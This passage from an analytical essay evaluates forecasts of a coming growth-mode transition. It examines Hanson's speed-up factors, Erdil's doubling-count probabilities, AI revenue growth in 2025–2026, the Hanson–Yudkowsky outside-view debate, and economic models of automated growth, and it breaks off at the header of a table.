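The formula gives a 14% chance of a transition within two more doublings, or about 40 years at the recent pace, and a 29% chance within five, or a century. The median is about 11 doublings, or 220 years. Erdil also gives a rougher estimate, in which ten doublings without a transition suggest a chance of about 10% per doubling and a median of seven doublings. The formula gives a later median because it allows that the true chance may be much lower. Its results hardly depend on when industry began. If the industrial mode has lasted only 7.5 doublings, the chance of a transition within two more is 15%.

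Erdil compared this with a Pareto distribution, in which a few modes last vastly longer than the others. Applying his description of the method to the same data gives a median of about 175 further doublings and a one in four chance that the industrial mode lasts more than 9,000 doublings in total. Even 175 doublings would multiply the size of the economy by a number with more than 50 digits. Erdil doubts that 9,000 are physically possible and mainly relies on the exponential version.

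Neither version accounts for how close the two past lengths are. The longer is 1.2 times the shorter, and two draws from an exponential distribution would be at least that close about 9% of the time. This is mild evidence that modes tend to last for a typical number of doublings, as Hanson's argument requires. One can include this evidence by assuming a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, again with a standard prior.

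| Assumed distribution of mode lengths | Transition within two doublings | Transition within five doublings | Median number of further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48% | 70% | 2 |
| Exponential | 14% | 29% | 11 |
| Pareto | 5% | 10% | about 175 |

All three rows use the same past lengths and the same ten doublings survived, so they differ only in the assumed distribution. The medians are roughly 40, 220 and 3,500 years. Erdil also tried a gamma distribution, which can represent lengths that cluster together, and reports results only somewhat more pessimistic than the exponential ones. The normal distribution probably gives too much weight to two similar numbers, particularly since Hanson's choices about where eras begin helped to produce them. But the table shows that the historical record could support either a transition within the lifetime of people now alive or one many centuries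 away.

### How strong would evidence about AI have to be?

Erdil used his 14% probability of a transition within two doublings as a starting point for judging forecasts about AI. Raising that probability to 50% means moving the odds from about 1:6 to 1:1, which requires a Bayes factor of about six. The current evidence must therefore be about six times as probable if a transition is at most two doublings away as it is if the transition is further off. When he made the calculation, he thought the available evidence came "nowhere close".

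He gave some weight to evidence about AI. He thought it favoured a transition two to five doublings away over any other date, and he gave a 65% chance that AI would be the cause of any transition in the next hundred years or so. But he objected that people were forecasting straight from this evidence without first asking how rare transitions have been.

Erdil's later forecasts are shorter, though they concern different events. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion with the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, he expected it to take 40 years before 99% of fully remote jobs could be automated. Cotra's median was 13 years and Kokotajlo's was 4. By April 2025, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025), his median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with around a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*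 gives his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060.

The years from 2025 to 2060 cover less than two doublings of the world economy, so Erdil now expects something dramatic sooner than the historical calculation alone suggests. But growth of 5% a year would be only about twice the recent American rate, while in Hanson's pattern growth speeds up 60-fold or more. The two forecasts are compatible if 5% growth comes early in the transition, or if AI speeds up growth without starting a new mode.

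### A small sector that grows at the new rate

Hanson expects the next growth mode to be growing on a small scale, at about its final speed, well before it affects total growth. His historical example is scientific journals, which doubled about every 15 years from 1750. Between about 1650 and 1750, both journals and scientific societies had doubled roughly every 30 years.

World product did not grow at a comparable rate until around 1950, so the growth of the journals was a sign of the transition two centuries early, though almost nobody could have known to look for it. Erdil points out that industry was not growing much faster than anything else in 1400, and he concludes from the past cases that people can see a transition coming less than half a doubling time ahead. Two centuries is about a quarter of a farming doubling, which agrees with his estimate. For an economy that doubles every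 20 years, his estimate implies less than ten years' warning.

The warning could be much shorter if the next mode is as fast as Hanson forecasts. Suppose a new sector doubles every month and adds its output to that of the old economy. A year before it equals the old economy, it is 1/4,096 as large, which in a world economy of roughly $100 trillion a year is about $24 billion, the revenue of one large company. Two years before, it is about $6 million, too little for economists to notice. If the sector doubles every three months instead, it passes $24 billion three years before it equals the old economy.

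In 2000 Hanson's candidate was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. He called this only suggestive. Hardware was growing far faster than world product, but far slower than the doubling every few weeks that he forecast.

### AI revenue and computing in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have recently grown at rates within Hanson's forecast range. The AI figures in the next table come from Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026. The doubling times follow from his growth rates.

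| Quantity | Growth at a yearly rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World product, 2000–2019 | 3.6% | 19 years |
| Computing power available worldwide | threefold | 7.6 months |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, over six months | 8-fold | 4 months |
| The same, over the latest three months | 17-fold | 2.9 months |
| Revenue of Anthropic alone, over five and a half months | 85-fold | 1.9 months |

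In May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year. If it kept growing 85-fold a year, it would equal present world output in early 2028. Wiblin offers this as a naive extrapolation and warns that the growth rates are averages over very short periods.

Even this growth is nearly invisible in world product. Anthropic's $47 billion was about 0.05% of the world economy. If that revenue grew eightfold in a year, the recent pace of the two companies combined, it would add some $330 billion, or about a third of a percentage point of world growth. The true effect would be smaller, since customers partly pay for AI with money they would have spent on something else. A sector growing eightfold a year would add as much growth as the rest of the economy once its share reached about 0.5%. At that pace, Anthropic alone would reach that share in a little over a year. If AI revenue continued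 on that path, its effect on world growth would quickly go from negligible to unmistakable.

The comparison with journals supports Hanson's pattern less. The number of journals doubled every 15 years for two centuries, while these revenues have grown this fast for only a few months. Anthropic's revenue would have to double another 11 times to match the size of the world economy.

Internet companies came close to that many doublings and then slowed down. Erdil estimates that their worldwide revenue grew from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. Growth became ten times slower after the dotcom boom ended, and inflation-adjusted revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that a car's acceleration, extrapolated for long enough, would take it past the speed of light, so a trend is informative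 only if one knows what causes it and whether the cause will last.

Hanson expects such slowdowns because the size of the surrounding economy limits almost every fast-growing activity. Customers have limited incomes, and factories need workers, materials and power, so a large sector can keep growing fast only if its suppliers and customers grow faster too.

There are already signs of such a limit in AI. Revenue has been growing eightfold a year while computing power triples, so revenue per chip has to almost triple every year unless companies move chips from research to paying customers. Erdil found in 2025 that revenue per chip had hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT and was about $10,000 a year, close to world output per person. In 2026 it seems to have risen. According to Wiblin, renting a chip of the 2022 generation cost 50% more by July than in December, although the price of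 computing had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade. The number of machines that print the most advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year. The higher prices show both that customers value AI highly and that supply is not keeping up.

Extrapolations from the same industry can give very different dates. Erdil estimated that AI would earn about $20 trillion a year if it did all the remote work in the world. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would reach that revenue in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially at its past rate. But from early 2023 to early 2025, Nvidia's annualized revenue rose by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. Erdil prefers a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, seven doublings on this path take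 about 26 years.

In 2025 he expected a long wait partly because Nvidia's growth was slowing. AI companies' revenue in 2026 suggests a shorter wait, at least for now. According to the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Hanson tends to extrapolate from the share of all work that AI has automated. That share is still very small, so this method also gives a wait of centuries. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu reject that conclusion in the interview, and the method would indeed have forecast the industrial revolution poorly, because the new activity was tiny for most of the time it was growing.

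### Christiano's yardstick

Christiano has proposed a way to tell, while an acceleration is happening, whether it is gradual or abrupt. He asks whether world product will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If it does, growth will have averaged 19% a year for several years, far above anything in the record, before the first one-year doubling. If it does not, growth will go from roughly its present rate to an annual doubling with little time in between.

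Some of Hanson's forecasts are abrupt by this standard and others are not. His CES formula gives the following results for an economy that now grows at 3% a year and goes through a transition as gradual as the industrial one. If the final doubling time is three months, the first four-year doubling ends about four and a half years before the first one-year doubling begins. If it is one month, the four-year doubling ends almost exactly as the one-year doubling begins. If it is 2.3 weeks, the four-year doubling ends more than eight months after the one-year doubling has begun, so the transition is abrupt. A transition as sharp as the one to farming would be abrupt in all three cases.

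Christiano's example in *Hyperbolic growth* comfortably passes his test. World product doubles in the ten years to 2035, then in five years, two years and one year, ending in 2043. He says he has little idea whether such a sequence will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A start in 2025 would require growth to average 7% a year until 2035, about twice the average since 2000.

Christiano also counts doublings to estimate timing, but more loosely than Hanson. He imagines someone in 10,000 BC, when the world economy was doubling about every 4,000 years, who predicts that the industrial revolution is "a few doublings" away. Three doublings at that pace would take 12,000 years, which is very nearly correct. Applying the same rule today, he expects that in 20 to 80 years the economy will be doubling every few years. The rule works only if one uses the doubling time of 10,000 BC throughout. Growth later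 sped up, and world product doubled seven or more times before the industrial revolution.

A commenter on the essay objects that growth may already have passed its peak. World product has doubled three times since 1965, yet its growth rate has fallen from about 6% a year to 3.5%. The commenter says that the growth rate had almost always risen over earlier stretches of three doublings. The slowdown is a bigger problem for anyone who expects growth to accelerate continuously than for Hanson, who expects it to be roughly constant until a new mode arrives. But it means that total world product shows no early sign of a new mode.

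World product may also be a poor warning signal for people mainly concerned about AI. An AI system could do irreversible harm, or give a small group lasting power, before it visibly affected world growth, and so before the four-year doubling.

### Hanson's later revisions

Hanson has become less confident that the next transition will come soon. His early forecasts put it within 50 or 100 years. After the release of ChatGPT, he wrote in *AI Risk Again* that if past trends continue, the transition is likely "in the next few centuries". He expects it to last roughly a decade, twice as long as he allowed in *Testing My Growth Model*. He expects the economy to double every few months or faster afterward. He still considers AI the most likely cause, and he thinks another, even faster mode might plausibly follow within a year or two.

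He makes a larger change in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*. There he expects that, by default, the world economy will decline for several centuries, starting in about 40 years, and that innovation will largely stop. The cause is falling fertility, which shrinks the population and therefore the economy. Hanson has long argued that people improve products and methods mostly by using them, so they improve more slowly in a smaller economy. He expects population to grow again only when insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, have become a large part of it. Those groups would have little interest in reviving innovation.

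Hanson thinks large enough government payments to parents could prevent this, but he doubts that elites would accept the cultural changes needed to raise fertility. He sees only "off chances" that people will develop human-level AI before the decline begins. If they did, machines could replace the missing workers and inventors, and low fertility would matter much less for growth.

This forecast doesn't change the number of doublings needed before a transition, but that number no longer implies a date. If world product is falling, a mode that needs one or two more doublings could take centuries to complete them. At the recent pace, 40 years is enough for about two doublings, and Erdil's exponential calculation gives a 14% chance of a transition in that time. Hanson's mention of an off chance is much closer to that figure than to his 2008 statement that the transition was already overdue.

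## How much can two or three past transitions tell us?

Two past speed-ups are weak evidence about the size of a third, even if one accepts Hanson's figures and assumes that the next transition will be of the same kind. His forecast of a doubling time of about two weeks looks more certain than two cases justify because he adds a third case, the growth of animal brains, and takes the speed-up factors from the curve on which they agree best.

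### The next factor, if the cases are exchangeable

Hanson assumes that each transition's speed-up is a new draw from one unchanging distribution. A weaker assumption is enough for a first calculation, namely that the cases are exchangeable, so that their order carries no information. Suppose there have been n past factors. The next one makes n + 1, and each of them is equally likely to be the largest. The next factor therefore has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of exceeding all the past ones, and the same probability of falling below them all. The probability that it lands between the past extremes is what remains:

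(n − 1) / (n + 1)

This is one third for two cases and one half for three. It would take 19 past transitions to reach 90%.

If another transition comes, Hanson's rounded factors of 60 and 250 and a present doubling time of 15 years imply a one-in-three chance that the next economy would double every three weeks to three months. There is also a one-in-three chance that it would double faster than that, and the same chance that it would double more slowly.

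### Prediction intervals

The rule of thirds gives no idea how far outside the past range the next factor might fall. For that one has to assume a shape for the distribution. A natural choice is that the logarithms of the factors follow a normal distribution, which makes a factor of 200 as far from 100 as 400 is from 200. The standard prediction interval for one more case is then

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

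where s is the standard deviation of the past logarithms. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the fact that a few cases give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Hanson published no such intervals, and the ones below are new calculations from his factors. On his CES curve, the doubling time halved 7.9 times with farming and 7.2 times with industry. The mean is 7.55 and s is 0.495. For two cases and a 95% interval, t is 12.7, so the interval extends 7.7 halvings either side of the mean. Converted back into factors, it runs from 0.9 to about 39,000. Starting from the curve's final doubling time of 6.3 years, the next economy could double every seven years or every hour and a half. (Even the rounding matters here. The unrounded factors of 246 and 144 give an interval from 0.5 to 68,000.)

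The table gives the same calculation for other sets of factors. The last column is the probability of a doubling time between a week and a month, the range forecast in the IEEE Spectrum article. Each probability is calculated from that curve's own doubling time for industry.

| Factors used | Cases | 80% interval | 95% interval | A week to a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES curve | 2 | 51 to 680 | 0.9 to 39,000 | 66% |
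| CES curve, with animal brains | 3 | 100 to 310 | 50 to 650 | 86% |
| Rounded figures of 2008 | 2 | 3 to 5,500 | under 0.0001 to 800 million | 22% |
| Rounded figures, with animal brains | 3 | 27 to 630 | 4 to 4,700 | 29% |
| Sum of four exponentials, every jump, with animal brains | 4 | 1 to 1,500 | 0.03 to 48,000 | 13% |

On the 2008 figures, the 80% interval corresponds to a doubling time between one day and five and a half years. The same forecast has a probability of 86% or 13%, depending on which curve and which cases are used.

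Some of these limits are absurd. A factor below 1 would be a slowdown, and an economy that grew 800 million times as fast as the present one would double in less than a second. It is legitimate to reject such values using knowledge from outside the sample, about physics or how quickly people can build things. But that knowledge, rather than the historical pattern, is then what narrows the forecast.

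### Why the brain factor matters so much

Adding animal brains to the CES factors shrinks the ratio between the top and bottom of the 95% interval from about 43,000 to 14. The addition changes the estimate of how much factors vary but hardly changes the average factor.

Two cases give only one difference from which to estimate the spread. That difference can be small even when the true spread is large, because two draws from a very wide distribution can fall close together by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate with two cases, and from 0.5 to 6 times with three. Because the third case reduces this uncertainty, the multiplier t falls from 12.7 to 4.3, which accounts for most of the narrowing in the forecast range. The rest comes mainly from the brain factor being close to the industry factor (7.3 halvings against 7.2).

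That closeness depends on how one converts brain volume into economic output. Nobody knows how to measure the value for this case, which does more than the others to make the forecast precise. Using the square of brain volume gives a factor of about 75, and the interval would run from 9 to 2,200. Using the square root gives a factor of about 300, and the interval would run from 33 to 1,500.

### A forecast from the farming era

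Hanson admits that his predictions look fantastic, but argues that similar predictions before earlier transitions would have looked just as fantastic. One can check what his method would have predicted if a farmer who knew the growth rates of brains, foragers and farmers had applied it to an economy that doubled every 900 years.

Dividing 900 years by the two earlier factors, about 150 and 250, gives a next doubling time of roughly four to six years. The industrial economy has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so the farmer would have been wrong by a factor of about three or four. That is impressive for someone who had never seen an economy grow by 1% a year. An 80% prediction interval, calculated as above, would have done a little better. It runs from about one year to 19, which includes 15 but not 20.

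The method would have predicted the timing badly. Foraging had lasted about nine doublings and brain growth 16. If farming became dominant in 4856 BC, as on the CES curve, these counts put the next transition in about AD 3200 or AD 9700. It came more than a thousand years before the earlier date. A single test can't settle much, and this one favors the method, since no farmer would have known to include animal brains. Still, the result suggests that the method can give the rough size of a speed-up but not its date.

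### Reasons to doubt that the cases are exchangeable

Hanson picked the eras after seeing the whole record. He had limited room to adjust them, because historians already divided the past into foraging, farming and industry. But other lists were possible. His own paper mentions economists who modelled the rise of cities as a transition between growth rates, yet his list omits it. In the 2008 debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky objected that farming "sets too low a standard". The two past events he thought comparable to advanced AI were the first self-replicating molecules and the appearance of human intelligence.

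The choice of eras also affects the factors. Hanson's list includes only episodes in which growth sped up enormously, so it could hardly contain a factor of two or three. The next major change in the growth rate need not be that large. If AI raised world growth from 3% to 10% a year and held it there, the change would be historic but far smaller than either past transition.

Hanson tried several curves before he settled on the CES combination, and the prediction intervals don't account for this search. The intervals also treat the factors as exact, although the farming factor alone could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 400. Both omissions make the intervals too narrow.

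The order of the cases may carry information. The factor fell from 250 for farming to 60 for industry, but two cases are too few to distinguish a downward trend from chance. If the factor shrank by the same proportion again, the next one would be about 14 and the economy would come to double about once a year. On the CES curve, the same reasoning gives a factor of 84 and a doubling time of about four weeks. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 blog post, Hanson argues that the groups that start a new growth mode have gained less over everyone else with each transition, partly because people have become better at sharing information. If transitions have changed systematically in that respect, their speed-ups may have changed too.

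Exchangeability must also fail eventually. Suppose every new mode grows 100 times as fast as the last and ends after eight doublings. The mode after industry would double every eight weeks and last a little over a year. The one after that would last four days, and the next about an hour. All the modes after industry would together last less than fifteen months, and world product would be infinite by the end. Hanson sees this and asks only whether a world that has changed growth modes several times might do so once more. But the assumption that makes one more transition look normal would make every later one look normal too. Physical limits must stop the series at some point, and the past factors don't show whether they will do so before or after the next transition.

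Finally, nobody has counted the occasions when growth might have sped up and did not. In the debate, Hanson calls groups of tools that improve one another "storms". He says they usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history changed world growth substantially. One of his examples of a storm that ran out is the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help his team build still better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate video conferencing and hypertext. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without having become radically more productive, even at making tools.

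Counting such failures would not change the estimate of how large a speed-up is when one occurs, but it would matter a great deal for judging whether a particular technology is about to cause one. Three successes among 30 technologies that looked as promising as AI does now would be a rate of one in ten, while three among 3,000 would be one in a thousand. Erdil's calculation of when the next transition might come does not need this count because it is based on doublings of the economy instead of candidate technologies, but this also means it does not take into account that the present candidate is AI.

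### The dispute over the outside view

Hanson defends the forecast with a distinction drawn by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. People who take the inside view work through a project's details and tend to be too optimistic. Those who take the outside view look at how long similar projects took and tend to do better. Applying this to growth, Hanson says that almost everyone who writes about a coming transformation imagines how it might happen, and that errors pile up quickly in that kind of reasoning. He also expects people to find excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, as they did when they explained why the old rules did not apply to internet companies.

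Hanson does not claim that the pattern must hold. In IEEE Spectrum he writes that it would be foolish to confidently expect every pattern to continue, but also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". The article opens with him saying he expects a change more dramatic than the industrial revolution. On his blog, he called this opening a bit too bold and gave the wording of his last draft, in which such a change "may" follow.

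Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, replies with the Lucas critique from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, and some concluded that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that the relation had held while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect higher prices, and the relation no longer held. Predicting the effect of a new policy requires a model of how people decide, because a pattern in the results can disappear when its causes change.

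Yudkowsky argues that the growth record is a weak guide to growth after AI, because people with essentially the same brains produced all of it, and AI would change the speed, size and design of the minds that do the inventing. He compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its neutron output doubled every two minutes, and that slow pace depended on the small fraction of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. If the reactor had been slightly more reactive, it would not have needed the delayed neutrons, and its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this because he understood the mechanism, and he could not have learned it from a graph of the neutron count.

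Hanson could fairly reply that farming and industry were also changes in the causes of growth, and that he extrapolates from the size of past changes, not from the growth rate within an era. The critique therefore works only if AI would differ from farming and industry more than those two differed from each other. Yudkowsky claims that it would, which is plausible, since neither farming nor industry altered the human brain. But this is no reason to expect slower growth than Hanson does. Yudkowsky thinks Hanson's numbers are too low, though he offers none of his own.

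A deeper problem is that nobody has explained why the speed-up factors should be similar. Hanson's suggestion that each mode needs a minimum scale could explain why modes last for similar numbers of doublings, but not why the next mode should be about a hundred times as fast as the last one rather than three or ten thousand times as fast. During the debate, Yudkowsky asked why the transitions had been similar and whether the same causes were still at work. Without an answer, he said, nobody should be surprised if the series stopped, and he mentioned house prices, which had risen for years and then fallen.

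Yudkowsky's other objection is that people who use the outside view choose different sets of past cases, which he calls "reference class tennis". Hanson compares advanced AI with farming and industry, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil compares it with decades of steady improvement in computer chips. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes a third person, who placed it among beliefs in the coming of a new world and gave such beliefs a success rate of 0%. The outside view works well for predicting this year's Christmas shopping because last year's is obviously the right comparison. Yudkowsky takes disagreement about which comparison is obvious as a sign that the new case is too unlike the old ones. He adds that the resulting forecasts are more specific than anyone's knowledge allows, and the wide intervals above support this. He concedes that "I don't know, so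 you can't know either" is a suspicious kind of argument, and that complicated causal models are hard to test on so little data.

Hanson's replies in the debate were milder than his articles. Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the next mode were too fast, too slow or not exponential at all. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. He also wrote that he thought they both agreed that long-term trends suggest something about the future, "but not strongly so". He defended his choice of concepts more firmly. Yudkowsky quotes him as saying that people should first test new ideas on familiar questions, where they can check the results, and should rely on well-tested ideas when they think about the distant future.

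A chance of one half to three quarters that the series continues is still rather high. If the transitions are exchangeable, the chance that the next factor falls within the past range is one half with three past cases and one third with two. These figures do not allow for doubt about exchangeability or about whether another transition will come. Reaching three quarters with the 2008 factors requires counting any factor from 6 to 2,400 as roughly continuing the series, which would mean a doubling time anywhere between two days and two and a half years.

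Erdil had a similar argument with a commenter on his own calculation, who objected that two transitions are not a trend. The commenter argued that two events can be equally important without following a common law, and that calling them phases makes such a law seem more likely than it is. He added that even Kurzweil, whose forecasts many people consider naive, has dozens of data points for each of his curves. Erdil answered that Kurzweil's curves track individual technologies, which are only loosely linked to the whole economy. He also pointed out that everyone has to use some model. Economists commonly assume that productivity grows at a constant average rate, but that average has changed greatly over thousands of years. A model with phases fits the long-run record better and needs only two or three more parameters.

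Erdil's reply succeeds against anyone who treats steady growth as the neutral assumption. But even the best available model may tell us little, and Erdil seems to accept this. He thinks the methodology of Hanson's paper is poor, he uses only the lengths of past modes, and he does not take his own model's output as his forecast.

### Weaker conclusions from the same history

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, though he regards Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess about what happens if they do. His own argument requires only that growth has sped up greatly, whether continuously or in steps, which he thinks is enough to make another speed-up plausible. This is his reply to people who say that explosive growth would break a long record of constant growth, so that anyone who predicts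 it must meet a very high standard of proof. He thinks his case would be somewhat weaker if growth sped up in steps, because continuous acceleration would also support the theory that more output leads to more ideas and so to faster growth.

Two transitions are enough to refute the claim that growth never changes much, because a single large speed-up would refute it and nobody disputes that the industrial revolution was one. This argument lowers the standard of proof but does not meet it. It is also consistent with a third reading, in which growth accelerated for ten thousand years and then stopped accelerating for good in the twentieth century. That reading fits recent growth at least as well as the other two.

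In his report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson notes that income per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, but the growth rate of world product has risen greatly over 10,000 years. Without a trusted explanation of either trend, he would neither rule out another rise in growth nor confidently expect one. He calls this the ignorance story. He would give the recent trend more weight in near-term forecasts, because its data are newer and better, and the long trend more weight in forecasts further ahead.

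The record of tenfold rises in world growth contains only two intervals, which are as weak a basis for a trend as two speed-up factors. By Davidson's figures, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500, so a simple extrapolation puts growth of 30% only a few decades later. If the next rise had been shorter in the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years and growth would have reached 30% by 1950, which did not happen.

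Income per head has grown at 2% a year for a century and a half, but this is limited evidence that the trend will last. Income per head doubled a little over four times in that period, while world product doubled seven to nine times in each of Hanson's earlier modes before growth sped up. The comparison is inexact because income per head and world product are different quantities.

Economists who forecast growth think explosive growth is very unlikely. In the survey Davidson relies on, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The curves that best fit their answers imply a probability of explosive growth well below 1%. Davidson discounts these results for good reasons. The organisers showed the experts growth rates for the twentieth century only and did not ask about extreme outcomes. The experts also rated their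 own expertise at about six out of ten. Still, the survey is evidence that people who know the recent record well consider explosive growth less likely than he does.

Davidson's argument supports "some" probability without fixing a number, but Hanson's factors and Erdil's calculation give a rough one. Growth of 30% a year means doubling every 2.6 years, only about six times as fast as doubling every 15 years. With the two rounded factors and the normal distribution used above, the next speed-up would have an 88% probability of being at least that large. So two cases are fairly informative about whether another transition would bring explosive growth, but they are of almost no use in distinguishing a doubling time of a week from one of several months.

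Erdil's formula gives a 23% chance of a transition by 2100 if the economy keeps doubling every 20 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of explosive growth this century. That figure depends mainly on his assumption that mode lengths follow an exponential distribution. A normal distribution would raise it above 40%, and a Pareto distribution would lower it below 10%.

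## Do economic models of automation predict similar speeds?

Economic models can estimate, without Hanson's speed-up factors, how fast output would grow if machines did nearly all the work. Most of them give a doubling time between six months and three years. That would be far faster growth than any on record, but slower than the doubling every three weeks to three months that Hanson's rounded factors imply.

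### Labour from factories

Hanson thinks factories could double the stock of machines in weeks or months if there were enough workers to use them. In a common textbook formula, output is proportional to labour^0.7 × capital^0.3, so if the workforce stays the same, twice as many machines raise output by only 23%, and ten times as many only double it. Hanson writes in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that this is why economies now have to grow mainly through innovation.

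If machines could do the workers' jobs, factories could produce labour as well as equipment, and doubling both would double output. Output would then be proportional to the capital stock K, which now includes the machine workers:

Y = A × K

Economists call this the AK model. A is the value that one unit of capital produces in a year. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, then

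growth rate = s × A − d

Nothing in this formula slows growth as the economy gets larger. The growth rate depends on how quickly capital can reproduce its own value and on how much output people reinvest.

An automated factory complex worth $100 million that produces $200 million of goods a year after paying for materials has an A of 2. If its owners reinvest half of this output and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, the complex grows at 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9, or 90% a year, and doubles in about nine months. Doubling every month requires a continuous growth rate of 8.3 a year, so with half the output reinvested, the complex would have to produce its own value about every three weeks.

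Some factory equipment may be that productive, but an economy also needs houses, roads and power stations. The American capital stock is worth roughly three years of output, so A is about a third for the country as a whole. At that ratio, an economy that reinvested half its output would double only every four years, even if nothing wore out. Cheap machine labor would raise A, because buildings and equipment could run day and night with as many workers as they could use. Hanson's forecast depends on how far A would rise, which he does not calculate.

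A doubling time of about a month can come from how quickly a robot pays for itself. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour, and pays for itself in six weeks. If the owner spent all its earnings on more robots, their number would double about every four weeks. But with the exponents above, ten times as much labour in the same buildings would halve the value of an hour's work, and the robot would take 12 weeks to pay for itself. The number of robots could therefore double about every month while they were scarce, but the whole economy could not grow that fast until the rest of it had expanded too.

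### Hanson's model of 1998

Hanson had calculated much slower growth in 1998, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. That model divides the inputs to production into labour, computers and all other capital, with exponents of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. World product then grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

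Once computers are cheap enough, it pays to build machines that do human jobs. Labour then becomes another form of computer capital, with a combined exponent of 0.27. Halving every two years is a continuous price fall of 35% a year, so the growth rate becomes

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45

The economy grows by 45% a year and doubles about every 18 months.

Nearly all of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If prices stayed constant, the same formula would give growth of about 4.3% a year, no faster than before machines replaced workers. In the AK model, by contrast, capital can keep growing at constant prices because it can be used to make more capital. Machines replace workers in both of Hanson's arguments, but the growth comes from different sources.

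The 18-month figure also depends heavily on how strongly returns diminish. Hanson raised all three exponents by 20%, lowered the rate of general technological progress to keep present growth the same, and got a doubling time of under six months. Raising them by 28% in the same way gives about one month. With a 30% increase, the exponents add up to one, and the formula no longer has a steady growth rate. Hanson called his original values conservative because growth theorists often assume constant or increasing returns.

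He made technology a fixed trend for the same reason. When he let it improve with experience instead, a fall of less than 4% in labour's exponent cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. A slightly larger fall made growth accelerate without limit.

Hanson also estimated how quickly machines might take over jobs. He assumed that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up the scale of difficulty as in a job a quarter of the way up. If output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. That is well within the economy's current doubling time, as his historical pattern would require.

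### Later estimates for total output

Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving also explains how AI could push growth above 30% a year. More ideas once led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas, until falling birth rates broke the loop after about 1880. AI systems that could replace people in production and research would restore the loop, because higher output would pay for more AI systems. Davidson considers explosive growth plausible but far from certain, and stagnation plausible too.

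In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate growth without relying on new ideas. They combine the textbook formula with digital workers that investors can buy. If the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, hardware to match it cost about $15,000 when they wrote. At that price, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if people reinvest at least 20% of output.

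Without wear, their formula gives a doubling time of about 11 months for a $15,000 digital worker if people reinvest half of output, and five and a half months if they reinvest all of it. Hanson's one-month doubling time, with 20% of output reinvested, would require a digital worker that costs about $130. If computer prices halved every two years, the fall from $15,000 to $130 would take about 14 years. But the formula assumes that extra workers can make up for scarce buildings and equipment indefinitely, which becomes harder to believe as workers get cheaper.

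Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what happens when higher output funds more research. They use an estimate that 1% more research input eventually raises productivity in the American economy by about 0.32%. With that estimate, growth accelerates without limit if the exponent on capital, including machine workers, is above 0.68. They give widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century about even odds.

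A model in which growth accelerates without limit passes through every doubling time, so it cannot predict that the next economy will settle at a doubling time of one month. Under Roodman's estimate of how growth rises with the size of the economy, and without random shocks, output would start to double annually about 2.6 years before it became infinite, and monthly about 2.6 months before. Something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration, and that would determine the final growth rate.

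Later work looks more closely at physical production. *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast episode from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes an estimate of how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It puts the doubling time at roughly one year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

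Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* bases its estimates on past surges in demand, such as mobilisation for the Second World War and drone production after the invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. With a similar surge, output of four-legged robots would double every five to eight months, and output of more established types would double every 10 to 16 months.

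| Source | What grows | Main assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
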